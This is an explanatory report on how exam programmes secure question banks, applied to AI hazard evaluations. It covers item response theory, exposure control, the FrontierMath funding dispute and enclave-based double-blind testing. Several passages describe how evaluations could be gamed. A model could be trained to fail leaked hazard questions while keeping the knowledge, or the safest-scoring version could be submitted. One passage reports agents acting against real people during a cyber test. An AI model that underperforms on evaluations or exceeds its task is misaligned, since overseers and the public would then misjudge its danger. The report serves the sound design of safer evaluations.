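# Secure question banks and released sample questions: what AI hazard testing can take from high-stakes exams

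## Why exams and AI hazard tests keep their questions secret

Large examination programmes reuse many of their questions and keep them secret between uses. An *item* is one question or task together with its scoring rule. An *item bank* stores the items that test makers use to assemble tests, along with each item's statistics and history of use. A *form* is a particular set of items that a group of people sits. Secrecy lets a programme put an item on a second form without favouring people who saw it on the first.

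Organisations that test AI systems for dangerous knowledge also keep their question banks secret. A *hazard evaluation* tests whether an AI system has knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, for example by growing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. Evaluation writers worry about spoiled scores, as exam makers do, but also that a question about making a weapon may teach its reader something about making one.

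### What the exam scores are for

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a survey of what American schoolchildren know and can do. Congress requires it, and a federal agency, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), runs it. According to NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* (2017), the main survey samples pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 and reports on the nation, the states and some large urban districts. A separate long-term series has tracked reading since 1971. No pupil gets a score, because each answers too small a part of the item pool to be judged individually, but the combined answers of thousands of pupils are enough to assess a state. NAEP's *National Data Explorer Tool Help* says that results cover populations and subgroups, such as fourth-graders or female students, and never individual students or schools. The statute in GovInfo's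 *Title 20—Education* also prohibits federal officials from using the survey's items or data to rank or evaluate individual students or teachers.

The SAT gives each person a score. Its primary purpose, according to College Board's *SAT* statement of intended uses, is to assess readiness for college and careers, and admissions officers use the scores to compare applicants. How much weight they give the scores has changed a good deal. Camara, Liu and Mattern (2025), in *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*, report that for 2024 admission more than 1,900 four-year colleges, 85% of the total, did not require the SAT or its competitor, the ACT. Several highly selective universities, including Harvard, Yale and MIT, then announced that they would require tests again for 2025. One reason they gave was that, in their own research, test scores were the best single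 predictor of success at college. At colleges that use the scores, an applicant who has seen the questions in advance has an advantage over one who has not.

State medical boards use the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to help decide whether to grant a doctor a licence, which is the government's permission to practise. The programme dates from 1992, and all 50 state boards accept it (USMLE, 2024). It consists of three exams, called Steps, which doctors take at different points in their training. Licensing exams exist to protect the public by checking that a candidate has at least the minimum competence the work requires (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025, in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*). A pass is not enough to get a licence, since boards also set requirements for education and supervised experience. But a USMLE score matters mainly as a pass or a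 fail, and a wrong pass can put an unfit doctor in front of patients.

### Who writes, runs and reads hazard evaluations

A typical biology hazard evaluation tests whether a model can help with difficult laboratory work. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions describe a virology experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the fix, which draws on practical knowledge that laboratories seldom write down. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and that AI models had already scored higher. Developers have also used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, for both biology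 and chemistry. Cyber evaluations often use tasks instead of questions. The evaluator gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) a target system and records how far it gets.

AI developers write and run many of these tests themselves. When Epoch AI looked into biology testing at eight developers, four had released no information on whether they did any. Outside testers include SecureBio, the RAND Corporation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developers' own staff see the results first and use them to choose safeguards. Anthropic, for example, put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Governments may see more of the evidence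 than the public, which usually gets a summary in the document a developer publishes alongside a model.

The position of outside testers was unsettled in late 2026. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. AISI had also stopped some work itself after agents with internet access acted against real people, well outside their task, during a cyber evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around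 the start of October.

Of the three exams, the USMLE is closest in purpose to a hazard evaluation, because both help someone decide whether a test-taker's knowledge is above a threshold. The medical board needs to know that a candidate has enough knowledge, whereas the AI evaluator is checking for too much. The model's owner, unlike an exam candidate, therefore usually prefers a low score, and this difference affects nearly every procedure an evaluator might borrow from exams.

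### What a score can support

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of scores. Shepard (2016) credits this definition to the joint *Standards* of the American professional associations for testing, and stresses that interpretation and use form one idea. So no test is valid in general. For example, NAEP results can be good evidence about Ohio's fourth-graders as a group without being evidence about any one child in Cleveland.

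A test's *construct* is the ability or knowledge its makers want to measure. Scores become less valid when something else affects them, as when an arithmetic test full of long sentences partly measures reading. The construct is hard to define in a hazard evaluation because the claim people care about ("this model could help an untrained person produce a pathogen") is much broader than what the test measures ("this model answers virology questions well"). Epoch AI judged that low scores on the biology benchmarks were a good sign that a model added little risk, but that high scores were ambiguous because a written test leaves out manual skill and access to a laboratory. Even low scores are reassuring only if the test drew out everything the model could do.

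Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe *reliability* as the extent to which scores stay the same when the measurement is repeated, for example with different but comparable items or on different days. Testers often express it as a coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. If the candidates' scores have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 10 of it, the reliability is 0.90, and the typical error in one person's score is the square root of 10, a little over 3 points. The tester has to decide what counts as a repetition. For an AI model, rewording the question should probably count, because a language model can change its answer over a minor spelling error or a synonym, as Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*.

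A test can be highly reliable and still support the wrong conclusion. If every candidate in a medical exam has memorised the answer key, their scores will barely change from one sitting to the next, but the scores won't measure how much medicine they know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, treats reliability as more or less solved for AI tests and validity as the hard part, which no purely statistical procedure can settle.

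### A model of one answer

A raw percentage depends on which items happened to be on the form. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of models that separate the test-taker's ability from the properties of the items. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Discrimination, a, is how sharply that probability rises as ability passes the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0 and a test-taker with θ = 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. On a harder item, with b = 2, the same test-taker's probability would be about 0.27. Many programmes add a third parameter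 for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and the formula Zhuang and colleagues give reduces to this one when guessing is zero.

The scale has no natural zero. Testers commonly set θ = 0 at the average of the group whose answers they used to estimate the item properties, and make one unit equal to one standard deviation in that group. For an exam, the group is a large body of candidates. For an AI test, it is whichever models the evaluator ran, so "one unit above average" means something different once stronger models join the group. The mathematics seems to carry over to AI tests. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that the two-parameter model, and a simpler relative with a single parameter per item, fit AI benchmark data well. Its explanation is that right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty have the same statistical structure whoever produces them.

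### Two reasons for secrecy

The formula also shows how a leak distorts scores. Suppose our test-taker with θ = 1 has already seen the item with b = 0, so that it is now as easy for them as an item with b = −2. Their chance of a correct answer rises from 0.73 to 0.95. The scoring software still uses b = 0, and at that difficulty a 0.95 chance corresponds to θ = 3. A few dozen such items make a fairly good candidate look brilliant. Testers call seeing items in advance *preknowledge*. For AI models the usual word is *contamination*, because the test questions typically end up in the training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an early sign of this. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

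Secrecy that protects the meaning of a score can be called *validity secrecy*. All three exam programmes practise it. USMLE forbids candidates even to reconstruct questions from memory. NAEP doesn't report individual scores, but it does track trends, and a rise in reading scores would mean little if teachers had drilled their pupils on the questions. The law therefore lets the agency withhold questions for up to ten years if it plans to reuse them, or longer if the long-term trend depends on them. Anyone who knowingly discloses them without authorisation can be charged with a felony.

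Leaks are a greater concern in AI testing. A human candidate leaves an exam remembering only some of the questions. But as Truong and colleagues observe, an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the full text of every question to the company, which may log it. In a hazard evaluation, that company often has an interest in the result. It could train the model to fail those questions without removing the related knowledge, which would make the model look safer than it is.

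*Hazard secrecy* protects the public from dangerous information in the test. A question may describe a dangerous procedure, and its scoring rule may give the correct steps. Even the choice of questions can show a reader which obstacles matter.

A test question may need to stay secret because a leak would spoil the scores, because the question contains dangerous information, or both. Suppose a hotel gives new night porters a written quiz that includes this item: "The spare key to the safe hangs behind the boiler. Which two members of staff may sign for it?" A leak would let a porter memorise the answer and would tell a thief where to find the key. If the hotel moves the key but keeps using the quiz, a leak can only spoil the scores. If it drops the quiz but leaves the key where it is, a leak would still help a thief. Once it has moved the key and dropped the quiz, it can safely publish the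 item.

Exam programmes can publish an item after they retire it, because they no longer need to hide it. They can also recover from a leak by withdrawing the item and writing another. Neither remedy does much about a dangerous fact, which remains dangerous after a quiz is dropped, so some evaluators look to surrogate items, harmless questions that they can publish in place of the hazardous ones.

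Developers can also withhold details of a hazard test that there is no good reason to keep secret. Epoch AI examined a trial in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 that compared people planning a bioweapon with the model's help against people who had only the internet. The internet group averaged 25%, and one threshold for concern was a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%. Readers could not tell whether the scale went that high. Publishing the scale's range would neither help anyone build a weapon nor spoil the test. Epoch AI accepted that some of the secrecy was justified but doubted that danger explained all of it, because developers have an incentive to under-report what their models can do. Truong and colleagues would keep a test's content private but publish its design.

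Exam programmes have had decades to learn how to write secret questions, protect them, detect leaks, compare different versions of a test, and convince outsiders that the scores can be trusted. Many of their methods assume that candidates are people who forget most of what they read and want to do well, and that old questions are safe to publish. Anyone designing an AI hazard test, or deciding whether to trust a secret one, needs to know which of these methods still work when the test-taker is a model and the content is dangerous.

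## Writing, trying out and rotating the questions

### Planning, drafting and reviewing

Every item in a large exam starts from a blueprint, a plan of how much of the test goes to each topic and skill. NAEP's blueprint comes from the National Assessment Governing Board, the independent board that sets the survey's policy. The board's *Item Development and Review Policy Statement* (2002) requires the pool of items to match the blueprint's percentages at each grade. The blueprint outlasts any one set of questions, so later writers can produce new items that cover the same topics and skills.

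Hazard evaluators plan their questions from a *threat model*, an account of how someone might cause harm and what they would need to know, rather than from a school curriculum. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes drawing up threat models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before writing questions for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends tasks that match successive steps on a route to harm, so that the combined scores help estimate whether a model could complete the whole route. Such plans have less evidence behind them than a curriculum does, because few people have attempted these attacks.

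Writers draft more questions than the test needs. NAEP's contractor began with more than twice the required number, according to *NAEP Item Development Process*, an official description archived in 2008. NBME, the medical testing organisation that develops the USMLE with the Federation of State Medical Boards, trains a network of more than 400 medical teachers, doctors and other health professionals to write questions, and assigns each of them a set in their own field. Committees then revise and approve each question, sometimes over several rounds.

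The SAT's writers work from templates, which College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) calls parent models. Software generates child items from each one. In an example about the number of calories a brown bear needs each day, the child items can use different figures within the real range of 5,000 to 20,000, and changing the figure should not affect the item's difficulty. College Board checks this by trying out a sample of the child items on students. If the proportion of correct answers for any of them is more than 0.05 from the group's average, College Board withdraws the whole template. If the sample passes, the template's untried items can go straight into scored tests with the same statistics.

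Some hazard tests use similar templates. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats, available in versions with blanks for the organism and the location. The choice of organism can affect a prompt's difficulty, because a model may have read much more about one bacterium than another. An evaluator would have to try out two completed versions of a prompt before treating them as interchangeable.

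Reviewers then look for factual errors, unclear wording and unfairness. The Governing Board's policy gives the example of a geometry item that assumes pupils know the dimensions of a basketball court. A child who knows the geometry but doesn't follow basketball would lose the mark. The Board reviews items before the pilot and again afterwards, with the statistics. For WMDP, at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li, Pan and colleagues also removed sensitive and export-controlled material, a review that ordinary exams don't need. Each additional reviewer makes an error less likely but also adds to the number of people who have read the question, which matters more when the question is dangerous.

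### Trying the items out

Reviewers can judge whether an item is accurate, but exam programs have to try it on test-takers to learn how hard it is. NAEP runs a separate pilot in many of the states that will take part in the next survey, according to NCES's *Cognitive Items and Instruments*. NCES's *Create the Assessment* lists what the pilot measures, including clarity, difficulty and timing. The USMLE and the SAT instead place unscored questions, called *pretest items*, in live exams.

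The SAT has four modules, two in reading and writing and two in mathematics. Each contains two unscored pretest items, for a total of eight out of 98 questions. Students can't tell which questions are unscored, so they try equally hard on every question. The second module in each subject has an easier and a harder version, and students get one or the other depending on how they did in the first. College Board puts the same pretest items in both versions so that both weak and strong students answer them.

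At least 1,000 students answer each pretest item, and at least 5,000 answer items from each template. The statisticians flag an item for review if more than 90% or fewer than 20% of students get it right. They also flag it if the correlation between success on the item and overall score is below 0.20, or if stronger students tend to choose one of the wrong answers. The last pattern often means that the answer key is wrong or that a second answer is defensible.

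They also look for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when students of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. College Board rejects a template if the difference is large. The Governing Board's policy is more lenient. A statistical flag leads to a review, and the item can stay if it measures what the framework intended. An AI evaluator could run the same check on models from different developers, which might reveal an item that one company's models answer correctly more often than their overall ability would predict.

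The next step is *calibration*, estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination on the ability scale. College Board holds the scored items' values fixed and estimates the new items' values from the same students' answers. This puts the new items on the existing scale before they count towards anyone's score.

### Limiting how often people see an item

NAEP divides its items into blocks and gives each pupil only a few, typically two 30-minute blocks. Its *balanced incomplete block design* puts every block in each position equally often and pairs it equally often with every other block. With five blocks and two to a booklet, for example, ten booklets cover every pair, and each block comes first in two booklets and second in two. Each pupil then sees two-fifths of the material, while the survey as a whole covers all of it.

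NAEP can spread a full test over many pupils because nobody needs a score for an individual pupil. A hazard evaluator usually needs a result for one particular model, so it can't spread a full test over many models. It could still give different blocks of questions to different companies' models, so that a leak at one company would spoil only part of the bank.

The SAT uses many parallel forms, which are built to the same content plan and statistical targets. Software assembles them from the bank, and no two students taking the digital test get the same set of items. College Board aims to show any child item to at most 5% of students.

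Exposure is harder to control in a fully adaptive test, in which software re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and chooses the next item to suit. It usually looks for the item with the most *information*, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen the estimate. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, an item's information is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the candidate's chance of a correct answer. Information is highest when that chance is one half, and it rises steeply with the item's discrimination, a. The software therefore keeps choosing the same highly discriminating items. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 2,000 candidates who each answered 20 items from a bank of 400. With no limit on exposure, more than half the bank went unused. As Barrada, Mazuela and Olea point out in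 *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, this wastes the money spent on the unused items and makes it more likely that candidates will share the popular ones.

A common remedy is the Sympson-Hetter method, which dates from 1985. It sometimes holds back an item that the software has selected:

1. The programme sets a cap on exposure, say 20% of candidates.
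2. It simulates thousands of candidates and counts how often the software selects each item. Suppose the software selects one item for 50% of them.
3. It gives every item a probability of release. Items below the cap get 1. Items above it get the cap divided by the selection rate, which here is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40.
4. It repeats the simulation with these probabilities, because holding back popular items means that others get selected more often. It adjusts the probabilities and runs the simulation again until no item is much above the cap.
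5. In the live test, the software selects the best item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the item's release probability, the candidate gets the item. Otherwise the software sets that item aside for this candidate and tries the next best.

With Sympson-Hetter, the programme has to redo the simulations whenever it changes the bank, even by one item. Van der Linden and Choi, in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, refine an alternative that updates the probabilities automatically during testing. Sympson-Hetter also controls only the overall rate, so an item that 10% of all candidates see may still reach most of the strongest ones. Han tried a stricter version with a separate cap for each ability group, but the error in the scores rose sharply for very weak and very strong candidates because the bank had too few items suited to them.

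### How many items a bank needs

A cap on exposure sets a minimum size for the bank. Suppose that n people each take a form of L items, and that no more than a share r of them may see any one item. Together they see L × n items, counting repeats, and each item can supply at most r × n of these. The smallest usable bank is therefore

N = L / r

If each item can appear on at most 20% of tests, a 100-item test needs a bank of at least 500 items. The SAT has 90 scored items, so a strict 5% cap would require at least 1,800. A real bank has to be larger, because these minimums are enough only if the programme uses every item equally often.

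The formula also assumes that exposure is gradual. An SAT item that 5% of students have seen is still new to nearly all the others. But once an AI company has logged an item, it may train every later model on that item. A cautious evaluator therefore treats each logged run as full exposure and uses each item once. Twelve runs a year with 100 items each then require 1,200 new items every year. Sympson-Hetter doesn't help, since a 20% cap would still allow an item to appear in two of the twelve runs.

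Few evaluators have published what their items cost. WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or about $48 each. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, which would make it about $55 each. At those prices, 1,200 items a year would cost roughly $58,000 to $66,000. A demanding hazard test would probably cost much more, because WMDP's questions are multiple-choice and safe enough to publish. An evaluator who discarded drafts at NAEP's rate would also have to commission more than 2,400 to keep 1,200.

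Open-ended questions also take expert time to score. In the trial by Ackerman and colleagues, 15 experts each rated about 200 to 400 answers from the same model on five scales, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 rated answers in total. At three minutes per answer, this would take 150 to 300 hours, and the evaluator would need that time again for every new model. *ABC-Bench* cites the time manual scoring takes as a reason to design tests that evaluators can run in large numbers.

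Some developers avoid the expense by never changing the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures an AI model's knowledge of chemical threats with a fixed copy of WMDP's public chemistry questions. This makes it easy to compare models, but the questions had been public for more than two years, long enough to enter any developer's training data. SecureBio instead shares some of its tasks with collaborators, keeps a separate holdout set from all outside bodies, and regularly compares models' results on the two. An evaluator who can produce only 400 new items a year might save them for the four most important runs, such as those before a major release, and use older items for routine tracking.

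### Calibrating items on models

Even an evaluator with enough items may not have enough test-takers to calibrate them. Han warns that an exam with fewer than 100 candidates a year may never build a usable adaptive bank, and an AI evaluator may have only a few dozen models. If half of 1,000 students answer an item correctly, the standard error of that proportion is 1.6 percentage points. With 30 models it is about 9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. College Board's test of whether sibling items differ by more than 0.05 would be meaningless with so few models. The real uncertainty is greater, because models from the same family share training data and tend to make the same mistakes, so each one adds less evidence than an unrelated model would.

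The models also improve much faster than students do. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher reports that models had overtaken human experts on many biology tests within two years, and that many of the tests were close to saturation, the point at which the best models get nearly everything right. An item with a = 1 gives 0.25 units of information about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Models three units above that level answer correctly 95% of the time, and the item then gives only 0.045 units. The evaluator would need more than five times as many such items to measure with the same precision. Exam programmes retire items because too many people have seen them or because their statistics have drifted, but a hazard evaluator may have to retire an item because it has become too easy, even if it never leaked.

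One large calibration suggests that item statistics can transfer to new models, though less well to later ones. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted the three-parameter IRT model, which allows for guessing, to the answers of more than 3,000 language models on five general benchmarks. Their RMSEA, a measure of fit on which values below 0.05 are good and values above 0.10 are poor, ranged from 0.04 to 0.07. An earlier project, MetaBench, fitted some benchmarks well and one badly. Another, TinyBenchmarks, which tried to estimate up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models, fitted all five very badly.

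Li, Tang and colleagues then calibrated a set of science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used it to estimate the ability of 322 later models. The average error was 0.126 units, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by release date. That error would be tolerable for many purposes, but the questions were public and harmless, and the calibration used about a hundred times as many models as a hazard evaluator is likely to have.

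With so little data, a simpler model may be safer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares IRT models with one, two and three parameters per item on multilingual versions of a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark. The two- and three-parameter models fitted the data more closely. The paper also estimated item statistics from 80% of the AI models and treated the rest as new test-takers. The one-parameter model, which estimates only difficulty, predicted the new AI models' total scores about as well as those of the AI models used to fit it. The other two had a large upward bias on the general-knowledge benchmark for both groups. This error would make a hazardous AI model look more capable than it is, which is safer than the reverse but could trigger burdensome and unnecessary restrictions.

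Evaluators can use human experts to partly make up for the shortage of models. *ABC-Bench* calls for precisely specified human baselines, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses expert scores of 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions and 43.3% on its chemistry questions to help set its warning thresholds. Such baselines let evaluators compare a model's total score with expert performance, which a result like "one unit above the average model" does not. They are less useful for calibrating individual items, because an item's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for models. Testing experts also means showing each of them the hazardous questions.

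Another source of test-takers is a model's own *checkpoints*, the copies saved at successive stages of training. One developer may have hundreds, ranging from barely trained to fully trained, which helps in finding the level at which an item starts to become easy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies adaptive testing to models during training, using item statistics from 102 language models. But checkpoints of one model are even more closely related than models from one family, and the developer normally has to supply them. An evaluator can instead download open-weight models, run them on its own computers and calibrate items without showing the items to any company, although these models may be too weak to provide much information about the hardest items.

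Adaptive selection reduces the number of items in each run. Li, Tang and colleagues built a system that chooses at random among the five most informative items and stops when the estimate is precise enough, after at least 30 items. On one benchmark of 5,600 items, it needed an average of 41. Twelve runs of that length would use about 490 items a year instead of 1,200. But the system can only choose among calibrated items, and a new item has no statistics until some model has answered it.

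Adaptive testing may also be the wrong design for this purpose. Han points out that when a test only has to decide between pass and fail, a fixed form with its information concentrated at the pass mark can be more efficient. Hazard evaluators often have a similar decision to make, namely whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they could put most of their calibration effort into items near that threshold.

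An evaluator could use templates like College Board's to estimate statistics for questions that no model has seen. It could calibrate a few questions from each template on open-weight models and save the rest for the most important evaluations. This would work only if questions from the same template were equally hard for models, even though models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A developer that trained its model on one question might also improve the model's score on others from the same template. College Board limits the number of questions per template partly to keep its tests from becoming predictable, and a hazard evaluator would probably need a lower limit.

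## Controlling who sees the questions

### How exams do it

An exam programme has to know who has read its questions. For a paper exam, it ships numbered booklets in sealed packets, and staff at each site count them out and back in. The digital SAT downloads to the student's computer in encrypted form, and the student needs a code given out by the supervisor in the room to start it. USMLE candidates go to commercial test centres, where staff check their identity and watch them on camera. NAEP's own field staff bring the survey into schools and take it away.

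Candidates also have to accept confidentiality rules. As Truong and colleagues note, College Board combines its ban on disclosing questions with supervised testing, so it doesn't rely on candidates' promises alone. Candidates still have some reason to keep those promises, because a programme can cancel the score of anyone who breaks them, which could put years of a doctor's training at risk. An AI evaluator has much less leverage over a developer. It can refuse to test the developer's next model, but the developer might prefer not to be tested.

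The testing body is also separate from the candidate. College Board earns money from test fees, but one student's fee is a tiny part of its income, so it has no financial reason to care whether that student does well. A firm that tests advanced AI models may have only a few possible clients, so losing one would greatly reduce its income.

### What changes when the candidate is a model

An evaluator who tests a commercial model through an API, the company's connection for outside software, sends the company every question in full. If the evaluator runs 100 items ten times each to average out the randomness in the answers, the company receives 1,000 prompts, ten for each question. Tasks for AI agents expose more, because each step the agent takes and each reply from the target system also pass through the company's servers.

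Developers may be more likely to keep hazard questions than ordinary ones. They scan incoming requests for signs of misuse, such as questions about growing a pathogen. The system may flag such a question, store it and show it to an employee, even if the company deletes most other traffic.

The evaluator can at least keep the scoring rules private by marking the answers on its own computers, which matters because the rules may be more dangerous than the questions. But many evaluators use a language model to mark open-ended answers. If that model also belongs to a commercial developer, the evaluator sends that developer both the question and the correct answer.

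When developers test their own models, nothing has to leave the company, but the developer writes, runs and marks its own exam. Each of these jobs leaves room for judgement. Suppose a model answers 100 open-ended questions, and 52 answers are clearly right, 33 clearly wrong and 15 debatable. A strict marker gives it 52% and a lenient one 67%. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 60%, the marker's leniency decides whether they apply. An outside marker who doesn't know which model wrote the answers would remove this problem fairly cheaply. Replacing the developer's staff altogether would also sacrifice expertise, since they know the model best and can often get it to perform better than an outsider can.

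Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. Truong and colleagues warn that a private organisation that also sells its clients access or advice may shape its benchmark to favour them. Their example of a neutral tester is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs a long-standing test of face recognition software. NIST runs every vendor's algorithm in the same environment, on images the vendors have never seen, and often keeps the images secret afterwards. Vendors have to let NIST run their software, a condition AI developers have mostly resisted for their best models.

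### The FrontierMath dispute

A test can look closed to developers even when one of them already has the questions. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It made the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss them by email or draft them in online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

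In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the problems published a complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had not publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support until the day o3 was announced, and many of the mathematicians hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the holdout set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified o3's 25% score.

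Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. An outside reviewer who wanted to check the test would therefore have needed permission from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models were being tested.

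Several people who replied to the complaint doubted that a promise not to train on the problems was enough. One asked how anyone would check it. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from test questions without training on them, for example by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 100 problems, and each version would get 20% in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about 4 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will be about 26% on average. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* also raises the possibility that a developer could use the solutions to check a model that grades steps of mathematical reasoning, and then use that grader to help train the model being tested.

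None of this is evidence that OpenAI did either. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, partly because a company has no reason to fool itself about how good its model is. That argument is reasonable for a test that a company uses to guide its own research, but weaker for a hazard test, where the company usually wants outsiders to see a low score. It could try ten versions in the same way and submit the one that looked safest.

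After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It also prepared 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This protects less than a true holdout set would, because a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's page as of November 2026, OpenAI still had exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and the main change was that this access was now publicly disclosed.

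### What each side has to trust

An evaluator who wants to test a developer's model without giving the developer the questions has four main options.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | That the developer keeps no copy, on purpose or by accident | Very little, since the model stays on its own servers |
| Handing over the model's weights | Its own security, and that it has received the right model | The evaluator's staff and security for as long as the copy exists |
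| Testing on the developer's premises | The developer's machines and network | That visitors take away only what both sides agreed |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software in the enclave | The same, and that the results don't give away the model |

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) acknowledge in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and no-logging systems have been the usual protection for outside testers. These are cheap and work with any model. They can fail even when everyone is honest, because large companies copy data into backups and error reports that few employees know about. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. That research suggests how easily test material gets into training data, though it doesn't show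 that a no-logging contract failed. An evaluator would struggle to prove a breach without a whistleblower or statistical signs in the model's answers. Even so, a written contract is better than a verbal one because it exposes the company to greater legal risk if evidence comes out.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, as evaluators already do with open-weight models. Developers are reluctant to share the weights of their best private models because they cost a great deal to produce and a thief could run the models without any safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted weights of such a model to protect a benchmark. An evaluator might not want them anyway, since a small non-profit is unlikely to keep out state-backed hackers, which *Securing External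 Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists among the threats to outside testing.

Besides keeping its questions secret, an evaluator with the weights can look at the model's internal activity or train the model further to see what it is capable of. Tlaie and Farrell describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but can't copy the weights. They prefer testing on the developer's premises, though they don't consider it feasible at present. This arrangement resembles an exam held in the candidate's house, because the evaluator can bring the questions on an encrypted drive and watch the screen, but the machine that decrypts them belongs to the developer.

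A secure enclave is an attempt to build a neutral room inside a computer. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, worked on one such design with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. In it, the auditor supplies the questions and the code to run them, the developer supplies the model weights, and the auditor receives only the results.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

An enclave's memory is encrypted with a temporary key that exists only inside the chip. The cloud company that owns the machine should see only scrambled data, even if an engineer removes the memory and reads it directly. A procedure called *attestation* is used to check what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived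 from secret numbers burned in at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature.

Attestation alone isn't enough for two parties who distrust each other, because each also has secret code. The evaluator needs to know that the developer's code won't copy the questions out of the enclave, and the developer has the same worry about the weights. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined:

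1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them rents the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks for the signed hashes and compares them with those of the software it expects. The request includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
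4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise on.
5. They upload the real material. Either party can black out secret parts of its code, and a program checks that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
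7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party, or both, they chose in advance.

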